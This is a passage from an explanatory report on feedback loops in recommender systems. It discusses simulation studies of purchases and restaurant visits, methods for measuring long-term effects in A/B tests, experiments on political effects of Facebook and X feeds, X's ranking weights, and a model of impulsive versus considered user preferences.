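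An earlier paper, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the feedback loop increases individual diversity. It used only the Amazon data and compared six adoption rates at the end of 24 months. Going from no adoption to full adoption lowered individual Gini by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. The 2026 paper withdraws the conclusion about the loop because it now tracks individual diversity over time.

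The size of the individual effect also changed. In the 2026 version it is mild on Amazon, and with some recommenders individual Gini rises slightly at intermediate adoption before falling. The two versions differ in the users they keep, the years they cover and how much past data each retraining uses. The concentration of collective demand appears in both, so it is a more robust finding than the individual effect.

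### Restaurants in four metropolitan areas

Unlike songs on a streaming service, restaurants have limited seats, have to be within reach, and bring their customers into contact with each other. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) builds these constraints into a simulation of Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. The simulation uses six months of phone location data for 8,000 residents in Chicago and 4,000 in each of the other areas, with equal numbers from four neighbourhood income groups. Residents keep their real timetables, and the simulation changes only where they eat. The recommender suggests up to 20 places within a realistic distance that still have capacity that week. It retrains every week on the previous four months, and the timetable repeats to cover about three years.

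By the last six months, 21% to 71% of venues had no visits from simulated residents in the preceding three months, depending on the area and the algorithm. When the same algorithms trained only once, the range was 5% to 30%. In Boston, a recommender that ranks venues by a resident's own past visits left 45.8% unvisited with retraining and 15.1% without, so retraining accounts for 67% of the unvisited venues. Across all areas and the four main algorithms, it accounts for 55% to 75%. A venue that goes four months without a visit drops out of the training data, and the system stops recommending it.

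A venue counted as unvisited in this study may still be open, because only the simulated residents stay away. Tens or hundreds of thousands of other people in the data keep making their real visits. The main results also assume that the simulated residents follow a recommendation on every food trip. In Boston, lower adoption left fewer venues unvisited. LightGCN, an additional algorithm tested there, left 17.8% of venues unvisited, slightly below the minimum of one-fifth for the four main algorithms.

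To measure segregation, Weng and colleagues calculate the share of a person's company, $\tau_q$, that comes from each income group $q$:

$$S = \frac{2}{3}\sum_{q=1}^{4}\left|\tau_q - \frac{1}{4}\right|$$

The segregation score is 0 for someone who meets all four groups equally and 1 for someone who meets only one. Someone whose encounters are split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among the groups scores 0.27. In Boston, residents' real visits gave an average score of 0.291. The recommender based on their own past visits raised it by 21%, to 0.353, and the increase was at least 15% in the other areas. That recommender was also the most accurate of the four main algorithms at predicting real visits, so choosing by accuracy alone would have selected the most segregating algorithm in every area.

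Accuracy and segregation are linked because people often return to familiar places, so predicting that they will do so is accurate. But real people also try new places, and a resident who always follows this recommender rarely does. The 15% to 21% increase therefore depends on full adoption. The order of the algorithms is more robust, since in Boston it held at every adoption rate and venue capacity tested.

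A recommender that reduces segregation can also hurt businesses. UserKNN, which recommends places that similar people visit, reduced segregation in Boston to 0.225 but left 61.8% of venues unvisited because it sent many people to the same ones.

### A re-ranking remedy

Weng and colleagues then tested "tail-boost", which adds a bonus for less visited venues to any algorithm's score:

$$s' = (1-\lambda)\,\hat s + \lambda\,\hat u \qquad u = \frac{1}{\log(2+n)}$$

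Here $n$ is the number of residents who visited the venue in the past four months, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus, and the hats mark both parts as rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a busy restaurant has $\hat s = 1$ and $\hat u = 0$, and a quiet one has $\hat s = 0.5$ and $\hat u = 1$. The quiet one ranks higher once $\lambda$ exceeds one-third.

In Boston, Weng and colleagues chose, for each algorithm, the strongest bonus that lowered its accuracy on past visits by no more than 15%. The share of unvisited venues fell by 54% to 75%. Segregation fell by 4% to 14% with three of the algorithms and rose by 1% with the fourth. With the most accurate algorithm, segregation was still 13% above its real level. Anyone judging the bonus by a standard accuracy test would reject it, because the test measures the lost accuracy and none of the benefits.

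A personalised alternative, xQuAD, did much less. It matches each list to the person's past share of less popular venues, which is usually small, and its effect ranged from 8.7% fewer unvisited venues to 0.9% more. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) is more optimistic. It tests xQuAD and another re-ranking method in simulations of films, music and shopping, and concludes that such methods can have lasting benefits if engineers configure them well. The simulated users are equally likely to pick any of 30 recommended items, so an obscure item benefits as much from 30th place as from first. An obscure item low on the list would get less help from real users who mostly look at the top.

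### Language models in the loop

Language models can enter the loop as recommenders when people ask an assistant where to eat. Weng and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Chen, Weng and Moro, which found that such assistants expose venues unevenly across neighbourhoods. Such an audit measures the answers at one time, so it doesn't show whether the unevenness grows as people act on the answers and later models learn from the results. Weng and colleagues leave simulating this to future work because it requires a lot of computing.

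Researchers also use language models to simulate users, as Holzleitner and colleagues note. A language model can represent choice in much more detail than a short formula, but its assumptions are harder to inspect. A model trained on more text about famous films than obscure ones might pick famous films for that reason alone, and the simulation would then show popularity bias regardless of what the recommender did. The analyst can check for this by giving the model a real person's history and comparing its picks with what that person chose next.

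### Judging a simulation

A simulation's rules may produce its result whatever the recommender does, so the first test is to replace the recommender with random suggestions. *T-RECS* (2021), which introduced a software toolkit for simulating recommenders, applied this test to simulated creators who shift towards whatever users chose from their recent work. Each creator's output narrowed under every recommender, including the random one. The rule for creators is therefore enough to produce narrowing, and the recommender can only change how fast it happens. Weng and colleagues' results pass this test, since random suggestions in Boston left only 3% of venues unvisited and gave the lowest segregation of all.

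A result should also hold under a different model of user choice. Barlacchi and colleagues cite work by Zeng and colleagues showing that changing the model of user behaviour significantly altered the predicted diversity. An analyst can run the simulation with users who choose by rank, then by their own tastes, then at random from the list, and rely only on conclusions that hold in all three runs. Varying the adoption rate is a weaker check, because the rule for each kind of choice stays the same.

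Independent reconstruction also helps. *T-RECS* rebuilt the simulation of Chaney and colleagues from the published description and got similar patterns, though not the same numbers. The agreement is less impressive because the reconstruction required guessing at details, such as whether a new item stays on a user's list after its first appearance, and the version chosen was the one that came closest to the original. The original description also gives the length of a run as 1,000 steps in one place, while its training schedules add up to 100. *T-RECS* warns that errors in simulation code often produce no error message, and recommends publishing code and confidence intervals.

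The hardest requirement is a check against what people later did.

| Study | Comparison | What varied in the behaviour of users | Simulated choices checked against later real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Single training, ideal recommender | Effect of rank | No, the users are synthetic |
| Mansoury and colleagues | Start of the run | Nothing | No |
| Barlacchi and colleagues (2026) | Nobody follows recommendations | Adoption rate | None reported |
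| Weng and colleagues | Single training, real visits, random suggestions | Adoption rate | None reported |

Starting from real data doesn't meet this requirement, because the choices after the first day are still simulated. A rule for "independent" choice fitted to Amazon purchases also partly reflects the influence of Amazon's own recommendations.

Barlacchi and colleagues had real purchases for the two years they simulated, but used them only to set how much each person bought and when. A simple first check would be to compare the simulated Gini coefficient, overlap and repeat purchases with the real figures. If the simulation fails this check, it is a poor guide to what another recommender would do.

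Predicting the effect of a known change is a stricter test. In 2003, MovieLens replaced mostly random films with popular ones on its sign-up pages, which should have shifted the ratings new users gave. An analyst could fit a simulation to records from before the change, predict the shift, and compare the prediction with records from afterward.

Matching the direction of an effect in field experiments is weaker support for a simulation. Barlacchi and colleagues noted in 2025 that their results matched a randomised experiment on a retail site, where recommendations raised individual diversity and lowered collective diversity. Weng and colleagues cite a randomised experiment on Spotify that found the reverse. A simulation that can produce either pattern, depending on the data and the recommender, will match one of these experiments whichever pattern it produces.

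## Measuring long-term effects on the live system

Platforms mostly test changes with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a system, called arms, and compare what the users do. Unlike a simulation, an A/B test needs no assumptions about how people choose. But it detects only effects that appear while it runs and that differ between the arms.

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that tests typically last between three days and three months. Their paper draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, and cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most tests lasted two weeks or less.

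### When a short test gets the sign wrong

Sigerson and colleagues report two cases in which early results later reversed. Facebook removed several quality signals, including one that demotes clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the scores of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* describes a similar problem in search engines, where worse results make people search more at first and leave later.

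In these cases the test ended before users had adapted. The workshop's participants said that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to have half its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a test shows 28% of it after two weeks and 88% after three months.

Running a test longer doesn't fix two other problems. Engineers usually retrain one model on a log shared by both arms, so data from one arm affects the recommendations in the other. Creators respond to their whole audience, so they have little reason to adapt to a ranker that only a few per cent of viewers get.

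The workshop's participants considered reversals of sign rare and thought the published literature overstated them because they are interesting. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. This is good evidence about how users adapt over weeks, but no evidence about retraining or creators. When the model and creators are shared, two-week and two-month tests miss the same effects, so they could agree and both be wrong.

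### Long holdouts

The simplest remedy is a holdout, a random group of users who keep the old version for months or years after everyone else gets the new one. The size of an effect can change a lot over that time. Pinterest's notification badges initially raised daily users by 7%, but the increase later shrank to 2.5%. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

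During a holdout, engineers have to keep the old version working, and the users in the holdout miss any improvement. Detecting small effects also requires large groups. If the standard deviation of users' activity equals its mean, reliably detecting a 0.4% difference in mean activity takes about a million people in each arm.

The results of a long holdout also tend to become harder to interpret as the product changes. If engineers make 30 changes to the new version during the year, the final gap measures their combined effect, which could hide harm done by the first change. Even without new features, an algorithm that learns from its log will behave differently in December than it did in January. Sigerson and colleagues list such evolving treatments as an unsolved problem.

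### How Google measured users' learning

Google wanted to know whether people who saw many poor advertisements learned to ignore advertisements in general. Its researchers call this ads blindness, and they call the opposite, learning to notice advertisements, ads sightedness. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain why a long A/B test was not enough. Extra advertisements have an immediate effect on clicks, which varies with the season and with other updates to the system. Even small variations can hide the slower change in users, and the researchers found it practically impossible to correct for them with a model.

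Their first solution was a post-period, in which both groups get the same version after months of seeing different ones. Any difference that remains between the groups comes from what they saw before. The drawback is that the effect can be measured only after the treatment has ended.

The researchers added a second experiment to follow the learning as it happened. Google recognised users by cookies, small files that identify a browser. Each day, the researchers picked a new random set of cookies from a large pool that otherwise got A, and served them B for that day only. They compared this set with the group that had been served B all along. Both groups got B that day, so they differed only in their history.

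Write $Y_t(h,s)$ for the average outcome on day $t$ among users who have seen version $h$ in the past and see version $s$ today. The result of an ordinary A/B test then splits into two parts:

$$Y_t(B,B)-Y_t(A,A) = \bigl[Y_t(A,B)-Y_t(A,A)\bigr] + \bigl[Y_t(B,B)-Y_t(A,B)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the immediate effect of switching to B. The second is the learning effect, $L_t$, and the daily draw makes it measurable by supplying $Y_t(A,B)$. Across ten changes to Google's advertising system, learning roughly followed exponential curves with a common rate $\lambda$:

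$$L_t \approx L_\infty\,(1-e^{-\lambda t})$$

Suppose extra advertisements immediately raise ad clicks by 10%, but ad blindness eventually lowers them by 13% of the original level, at a rate of $\lambda = 1/30$ per day. The average gain over a two-week test is 7.4%. The gain disappears on day 44, and clicks eventually settle 3% below their original level. A 90-day study would capture 95% of the learning.

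Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, trace blindness and sightedness to the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked, including the pages they linked to. In 2011 Google changed its auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each advertisement. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and O'Brien report was good for both users and the business.

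People may respond differently to advertisements on other platforms. *Social media advertising loads as prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 1,810 Facebook users, in which a browser extension hid 82% of advertisements from some of them. This raised their time on the platform by only 6%. The finding is consistent with the Google result, since people can learn to ignore advertisements without spending less time on a site.

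The daily draw is harder to interpret on a recommender. A user who has seen B for three months has a different logged history from a user drawn that day, so the system shows the two users different items even when both get B. The second bracket then combines changes in users with changes in the system's data about them. The lasting rise in late-night use after the Chinese video platform's bedtime campaign, in effect a post-period result, had the same ambiguity. Showing both groups items drawn at random from a fixed pool, as in the jazz example, would separate the two kinds of change. The daily draw also works badly for changes that users notice, because B looks new each day to the people drawn that day.

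*Novelty and Primacy* (2021), from Microsoft, estimates learning without a second experiment by tracking how the gap between the arms changes with the time since users entered the test. However, a seasonal change in the immediate effect can look like learning, the problem Google's design was meant to solve.

### Predicting the long term from early signs

Few teams can wait three months for every decision, and the outcomes they care about are hard to measure anyway. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, point out that return visits are sparse and only weakly connected to any single recommendation. Teams therefore use surrogates, early measurements that stand in for a later outcome. A surrogate index combines several of them into a prediction:

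$$\hat Y = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S, X\,]$$

Here $Y$ is the long-term outcome, $S$ the early measurements and $X$ the user's features. Analysts estimate the formula from past data, apply it to both arms of a short test, and take the difference as the predicted long-term effect.

The central assumption is that the change affects $Y$ only through $S$, so among users with the same early measurements and features, $Y$ must not depend on which arm they were in. The relationship between $S$ and $Y$ must also be causal and the same in the new test as in the past data.

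Suppose that, in past data, a person's chance of still being active in six months is half a percentage point higher for each extra click per day. A new ranker adds two clicks per day, so the index predicts a one-point gain in retention. If the ranker got those clicks with misleading headlines, it may also have annoyed people enough to lower retention by three points. The true effect is then a two-point loss, which the index misses because the annoyance lowers retention without lowering clicks. The half-point figure may also be too high, since people with more free time both click more and stay longer.

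Pandora compared such methods with a 21-month experiment. Estimates from observational data were often biased, and some had the wrong sign. Effects predicted from an index of early measurements can also look more certain than they are. If the early measurements explain only 4% of the variation in the long-term outcome, the predicted effect has one-fifth the standard error of a directly measured effect. The narrower interval does not account for the possibility that the method's assumptions are false.

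Sigerson and colleagues prefer to learn the relationship from past experiments, by checking which short-term effects came before which long-term ones. But if one arm happens to get users who are slightly more active, it will look better both early and late, even when the two versions are identical. To avoid this problem, researchers can randomly split each experiment's users in half, then measure the short-term effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other. Most companies have too few long experiments to do this for many measurements at once, and those they have are a biased sample, because teams usually stop tests with very bad early results.

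Teams can also game a surrogate. If activity on the seventh day predicts activity two months later, a team can send everyone a notification every seven days. The surrogate will rise, but it will no longer predict the later outcome.

The workshop's participants found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the short-term value of the outcome itself, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. They judged a surrogate mainly by whether it led to the same launch decision as the long-term result, which is easier than predicting the size of the effect. The usual form of the central assumption behind surrogates fails for a permanent change to a ranker, because the ranker keeps affecting users after the early measurements end.

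### Separate training data for each arm

Suppose a new ranker gives some slots to untested videos. This immediately reduces clicks by 1%, but if every user had the new ranker, the reactions to those videos would improve the retrained model enough to add 3%. Launching it would therefore increase clicks by a net 2%.

Engineers test the new ranker on half of all users and retrain one model on the combined log. With half as many trials of new videos, retraining improves results in both arms by, say, 2% instead of 3%. The new ranker loses 1% by trying those videos, so it is up only 1% while the old one is up 2%, and the old one looks better. Conversely, a ranker that never tries new videos can look good while the other arm keeps supplying data on them, and then decline after launch.

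With separate training data, each arm's model learns only from its own users' reactions. In this example, the new ranker's measured gain over the old one is then 1%, which is still below the true gain but has the right sign.

The main drawback is that each model has less training data. A model for 1% of users trains on 1% of the log and may perform badly for that reason alone. Comparing it with the production model would be unfair, so the control arm should be another 1% of users with its own model trained on their data. Even then, the comparison may favour whichever ranker performs better with little data. Sigerson and colleagues warn that separating the data can itself create differences between the test and the launched system.

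The test must also run through enough rounds of retraining. If each round closes a tenth of the remaining distance to the stable model, a two-week test with weekly retraining covers 19% of the distance and a 12-week test covers 72%.

### Randomising groups or markets

Even when the two arms use separate data, their users are still connected to each other and to the same creators. A person whose feed changes may repost different things to friends in the other arm. One solution is to divide the network into groups whose members mostly interact with one another, and randomly assign whole groups to each arm. To keep creators in the same group as most of their audience, the groups usually have to be whole countries or language communities.

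Each market also needs its own model. If a single model learns from all markets' data, the new ranker's effects on that data will spread to the markets that don't have the ranker.

Randomizing by market gives less precise estimates than randomizing by user. Suppose annual growth in watch time varies between markets with a standard deviation of five percentage points. With 20 markets in each arm, the 95% interval extends about three percentage points either side of the estimate. With a million individual users per arm, it would extend only about 0.3%, under the earlier assumption about activity. Pairing markets with similar histories and choosing one of each pair at random can narrow the interval. It will still be too wide to detect the effect of most ranking changes, so the design is best kept for large changes that are likely to affect creators.

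| Design | What it can measure | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long holdout | Users' adaptation over months or years | Keeping an old version running | Creators, and the shared model |
| Post-period or daily draw | Users' learning, apart from the immediate effect | Months of treatment and a second experiment | Creators, and the shared model |
| Surrogate | A predicted long-term effect within weeks | Some long experiments to check it against | Effects that bypass the early measurements |
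| Separate training data | Retraining on each version's own data | Weaker models | Creators |
| Whole markets | Users, creators and retraining together | Very low precision | Small effects |

### A chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known experiments on feeds concern politics, and all of them randomised individual users. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election. For three months, some consenting users saw the newest posts first, while others kept the usual algorithm. The study had more than 20,000 participants on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram.

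After the change, people spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, political content rose by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, while uncivil content fell. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explains that untrustworthy content increased because Meta's algorithm demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation, and a chronological feed does not.

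The researchers found no significant effect on political knowledge, disagreement over issues or affective polarization (dislike of the opposing party). The margin of error for affective polarization was about 0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarization in the US rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or 0.026 a year, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as a year of the national trend.

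The surveys could detect some effects. In a related experiment from the same project, removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds lowered people's knowledge of the news but had no significant effect on polarization, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

### Moving hostile posts on X

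A switch to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; later version in *Science*, 2025). They used a language model to score political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. They counted posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes as hostile, and such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

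The researchers did this without help from X, using a browser extension that reordered the feed before participants saw it. The ten-day study was completed by 1,256 people in the summer of 2024, with the first three days serving as a baseline. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

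People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than their control group (95% interval 0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because two separate experiments found effects in opposite directions. Most participants had not noticed any change to their feed, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

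Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of each effect with at least three years of the US trend in affective polarization. The experiment can't show how long the effects last, because the final survey took place the day after a week of treatment. In surveys inside the feed, anger and sadness changed by four or five points out of 100, but there was no significant change in emotions in the final survey.

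The study found no significant effect on engagement either. In the experiment that reduced hostile posts, people reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group. The study was too small to rule out a real drop of that size, which would matter to a platform.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) tested switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one and vice versa in the 2023 experiment on 4,965 X users mentioned earlier. X let users choose between the two feeds at the time, and 76% of the participants had been using the algorithmic one. The researchers paid each participant to stay on the assigned feed for seven weeks.

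Turning the algorithm on shifted a combined index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right. The share of participants who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%, and the share with a positive view of Ukraine's president fell by 7.4 percentage points. These shifts occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

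Turning the algorithm off changed the index by 0.02 standard deviations. The reported significance level implies a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, so a reversal of the full 0.12 is very unlikely. This half of the experiment had 3,759 people and the other had 1,206, so lack of data doesn't explain the null result. Neither switch had a significant effect on party loyalty or affective polarization.

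Gauthier and colleagues relied mostly on participants' reports of which feed they used, and about 15% said they had not kept to their assigned feed. Only active users took part, and X could have changed its algorithm during the study without telling anyone.

### Follows that outlast the algorithm

The accounts people follow may explain the asymmetry. X's algorithm showed 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations than a chronological feed did. People who switched to the algorithm were more likely to start following conservative activists. Once a user follows an account, its posts keep arriving until the user unfollows it.

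Suppose a user follows 100 accounts, ten of them activists, and all post equally often. A chronological feed then contains 10% activist posts. If an algorithm always adds three percentage points to this share, it rises to 13% on the first day after the switch. Over the next seven weeks the user follows six more activists, so activists make up about 15% of followed accounts and their posts make up 18% of the feed. Turning the algorithm on has raised the share of activist posts by eight points, but turning it off now lowers it by only three, to 15%, because the user still follows the new accounts.

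In a Markov decision process, the list of followed accounts is part of the state. The experiment reversed the action but did not undo the algorithm's changes to the state. Google's formula makes the same distinction, and follows correspond to what it calls learning.

Gauthier and colleagues compared participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points, because few participants installed the extension that recorded feeds. People who turned the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

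This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again, so the two halves compare different people. Those who had chosen a chronological feed before the study may be more easily influenced by an algorithm, or may differ in some other way the survey didn't record. The result persisted after reweighting the groups to match on age, education and other known traits, but reweighting can't correct for unknown ones. Also, even if the follows last, turning the algorithm off would still have some effect, as in the example, unless most of the influence comes from followed accounts or the opinions themselves last.

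A post-period would test this directly. Researchers could turn the algorithm on for a random half of the users on the chronological feed, turn it off after seven weeks, and survey both halves some months later.

### Why the results need not conflict

| Experiment | Platform and date | Change | Views on policy or issues | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm off | No significant effect | No significant effect |
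| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm off | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm on | More conservative | No significant effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or up | Not among the main outcomes | Lower or higher |

The two tests that turned an algorithm off had consistent results. The Meta experiment didn't test turning one on, so it is unknown whether doing that at Facebook would have had an effect. A platform whose algorithm demotes unreliable sources may also influence people differently from one that demotes news organisations.

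Affective polarization changed only when researchers targeted hostile posts. Sample size can't explain this difference, since the Meta experiment was precise enough to detect an effect as large as three years of the national trend. The content of the treatment is a more likely reason, because Meta's chronological feed reduced uncivil posts but increased political ones, and these changes could have offset each other's effects on hostility.

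None of these experiments measures any effect of ranking on what people post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes this limit for the Meta result.

### Years of exposure

The feed experiments lasted from ten days to three months, and most participants had used algorithmic feeds before. If switching them to another feed had no effect, the algorithm may never have influenced them, or it may have influenced them years ago and the effect has lasted. Distinguishing these explanations would require people who had never used the algorithm, who are rare and atypical on a platform where it is the default.

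Even a decade-long holdout would not measure an algorithm's full long-term effect, because its members would still see posts written for the algorithm everyone else had and talk to friends whose tastes that algorithm had shaped. Comparing them with other users would measure only the effect of a person's own feed after the people around them had adapted to the algorithm.

None of these experiments measured what retraining does once users and creators have fully adapted to a model. Measuring that would require separate markets, each with its own model and training data, kept apart until users' tastes and creators' habits settle. Engineers would replace the ranker many times in that period, so the experiment would have to compare two fixed rules for retraining instead of two models. For example, engineers could always retrain on the whole log in one group of markets and only on randomly chosen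 showings in another. Even then, an experiment with a few dozen markets could detect only a large difference, and the result would apply to conditions during the years it ran.

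## Choosing what the system should optimise

Even a years-long experiment needs an outcome for comparing its two versions, such as time spent, return visits or what users say about their feeds. Before choosing an outcome, it helps to find out what the system optimises now, which may differ from what the company says it optimises.

### Reading off the objective

An analyst can infer the effective objective from three parts of the system and the time that each one covers.

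| Part | What it decides | Time it usually covers |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Which reactions the model learns to predict | Seconds or minutes after a showing |
| Score weights | How much of one reaction makes up for less of another | The same |
| Launch metrics | Which labels, weights and models engineers keep | Days to months |

Launch metrics can matter more than the weights. Engineers who keep whichever weights produce the most viewing time in a two-week test are in effect optimising two-week viewing time, even if no weight is applied to time.

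X, formerly Twitter, published the working weights of its "For You" feed on 13 August 2026. For each post, a model predicts the probability $P_k$ that the viewer will take action $k$, and the system adds up the probabilities using weights $w_k$:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k P_k$$

Antipov (2026) lists the weights in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"). Social Media Today gives the same values for likes and reposts.

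| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Ordinary sharing | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Suppose the model compares a holiday photo with a provocative claim, and only three of these actions are at all likely.

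| | Holiday photo | Provocative claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 3% |
| Chance of a reply | 0.5% | 3% |
| Chance of "not interested" | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Score | 0.053 | 0.079 |

The claim ranks above the photo because a predicted reply counts as much as ten predicted likes, even though the viewer is less likely to like the claim and four times as likely to mark it "not interested". It would rank below the photo only if the chance of "not interested" rose above 0.26%.

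The size of a weight is a poor guide to its influence, because its effect on ranking is the weight multiplied by how much the predicted probability differs between posts. After the release, some readers concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. X then added a note that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so predicted reports subtract on average less than half of what predicted likes add.

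Adjustments made after the initial scoring are also part of the objective. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, so such a post needs an initial score a third higher to rank equally with one from an account the viewer follows. X also lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and raises those of some posts from small accounts.

### How the weights change, and what they leave out

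The newest weights come from Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a private reader's account of the code from after 24 November 2026, so anyone relying on them should check the code itself. Mick gives a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying all of them by the same number leaves the order of posts unchanged. Since August, the penalty for "not interested" has grown by 29% and the weight on likes by 42%, so one predicted "not interested" now offsets about 79 predicted likes instead of 86. The penalty has become stronger relative to copying a link, which still has a weight of 20.

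The ratios have changed a lot since Twitter first published its formula in 2023. A reply then had a weight of 13.5, 27 times that of a like, and a reply that the post's author engaged with had a weight of 75, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a private analysis of the code.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out the limits of the 2023 release. Twitter changed the weights so often that it stored them outside the code and had to publish them separately. It could not release the trained models or the data behind them without violating users' privacy, so outsiders could not work out why a particular tweet had reached a particular person. The 2026 release contains much more, including the weights, but X still withholds the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks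 the rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

Published weights also don't reveal the launch metrics. In October 2026 Elon Musk announced one model to predict viewing time more accurately and another to find posts that people will read to the end. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* reports that he also shared a chart of rising "user active seconds", and that X had not disclosed how much influence the new models would have. The chart suggests that X cares about total time, but doesn't prove that X uses it to decide launches. In 2023 Narayanan warned that optimising for passive signals, such as pausing while scrolling, amplifies trashy content that people can't help looking at.

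### Impulse and considered preference

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models users whose actions can conflict with what they want, like a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps while hoping the host won't refill it. The platform in the model aims only to make users happy, but it infers what they want from what they do.

Each user has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a forward-looking side, "system 2". Items arrive one at a time. An item is worth $\bar v$ on average to system 2, and the user could get $W$ from doing something else in that time. After each item, system 2 wants more with probability $q$. Otherwise, further items are worth nothing to it. An item appeals to system 1 with probability $p$, and the user then goes on to the next one without deciding to. If the item doesn't appeal to system 1, system 2 decides whether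 to stay.

On average, a user sees $1/(1-q)$ items before having had enough and another $p/(1-p)$ on impulse. The expected length $L$ of a visit and its net benefit $B$ are therefore

$$L = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad B = \frac{\bar v}{1-q} - W L$$

Suppose $\bar v$ is 2, $W$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.8, and the platform gradually makes its items harder to resist.

| Chance that an item triggers system 1 | Items per visit | Net benefit |
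|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 10.7 if the user came | −0.7 |

Engagement rises while the benefit to the user falls, until a visit is no longer worth starting. A user who foresees this quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this with going "cold turkey", and observe that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

The platform could also have reached nine items per visit by offering things people want more of. With no impulsive viewing and $q$ at 0.89, a visit lasts nine items and the net benefit is 9. The two changes would get the same result in a test that measures session length, though one gives the user nine times the net benefit of the other. Return visits wouldn't distinguish them either, because this user comes back in both cases. They would give some warning if users valued their time differently,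 since anyone whose time is worth 1.2 instead of 1 would already stay away when $p$ is 0.8.

Whether more engagement is good depends on the content. Autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, may be harmful for some videos but not for others on the same site. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even small amounts of data beyond users' behaviour can help a platform distinguish between them.

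The model assumes that considered preferences are the real ones, but someone may feel guilty about an evening of comedy that did them good. It also assumes that users correctly predict how a visit will go. People who keep underestimating how long they will stay would return even when visits leave them worse off, and then neither session length nor retention would reveal a problem.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

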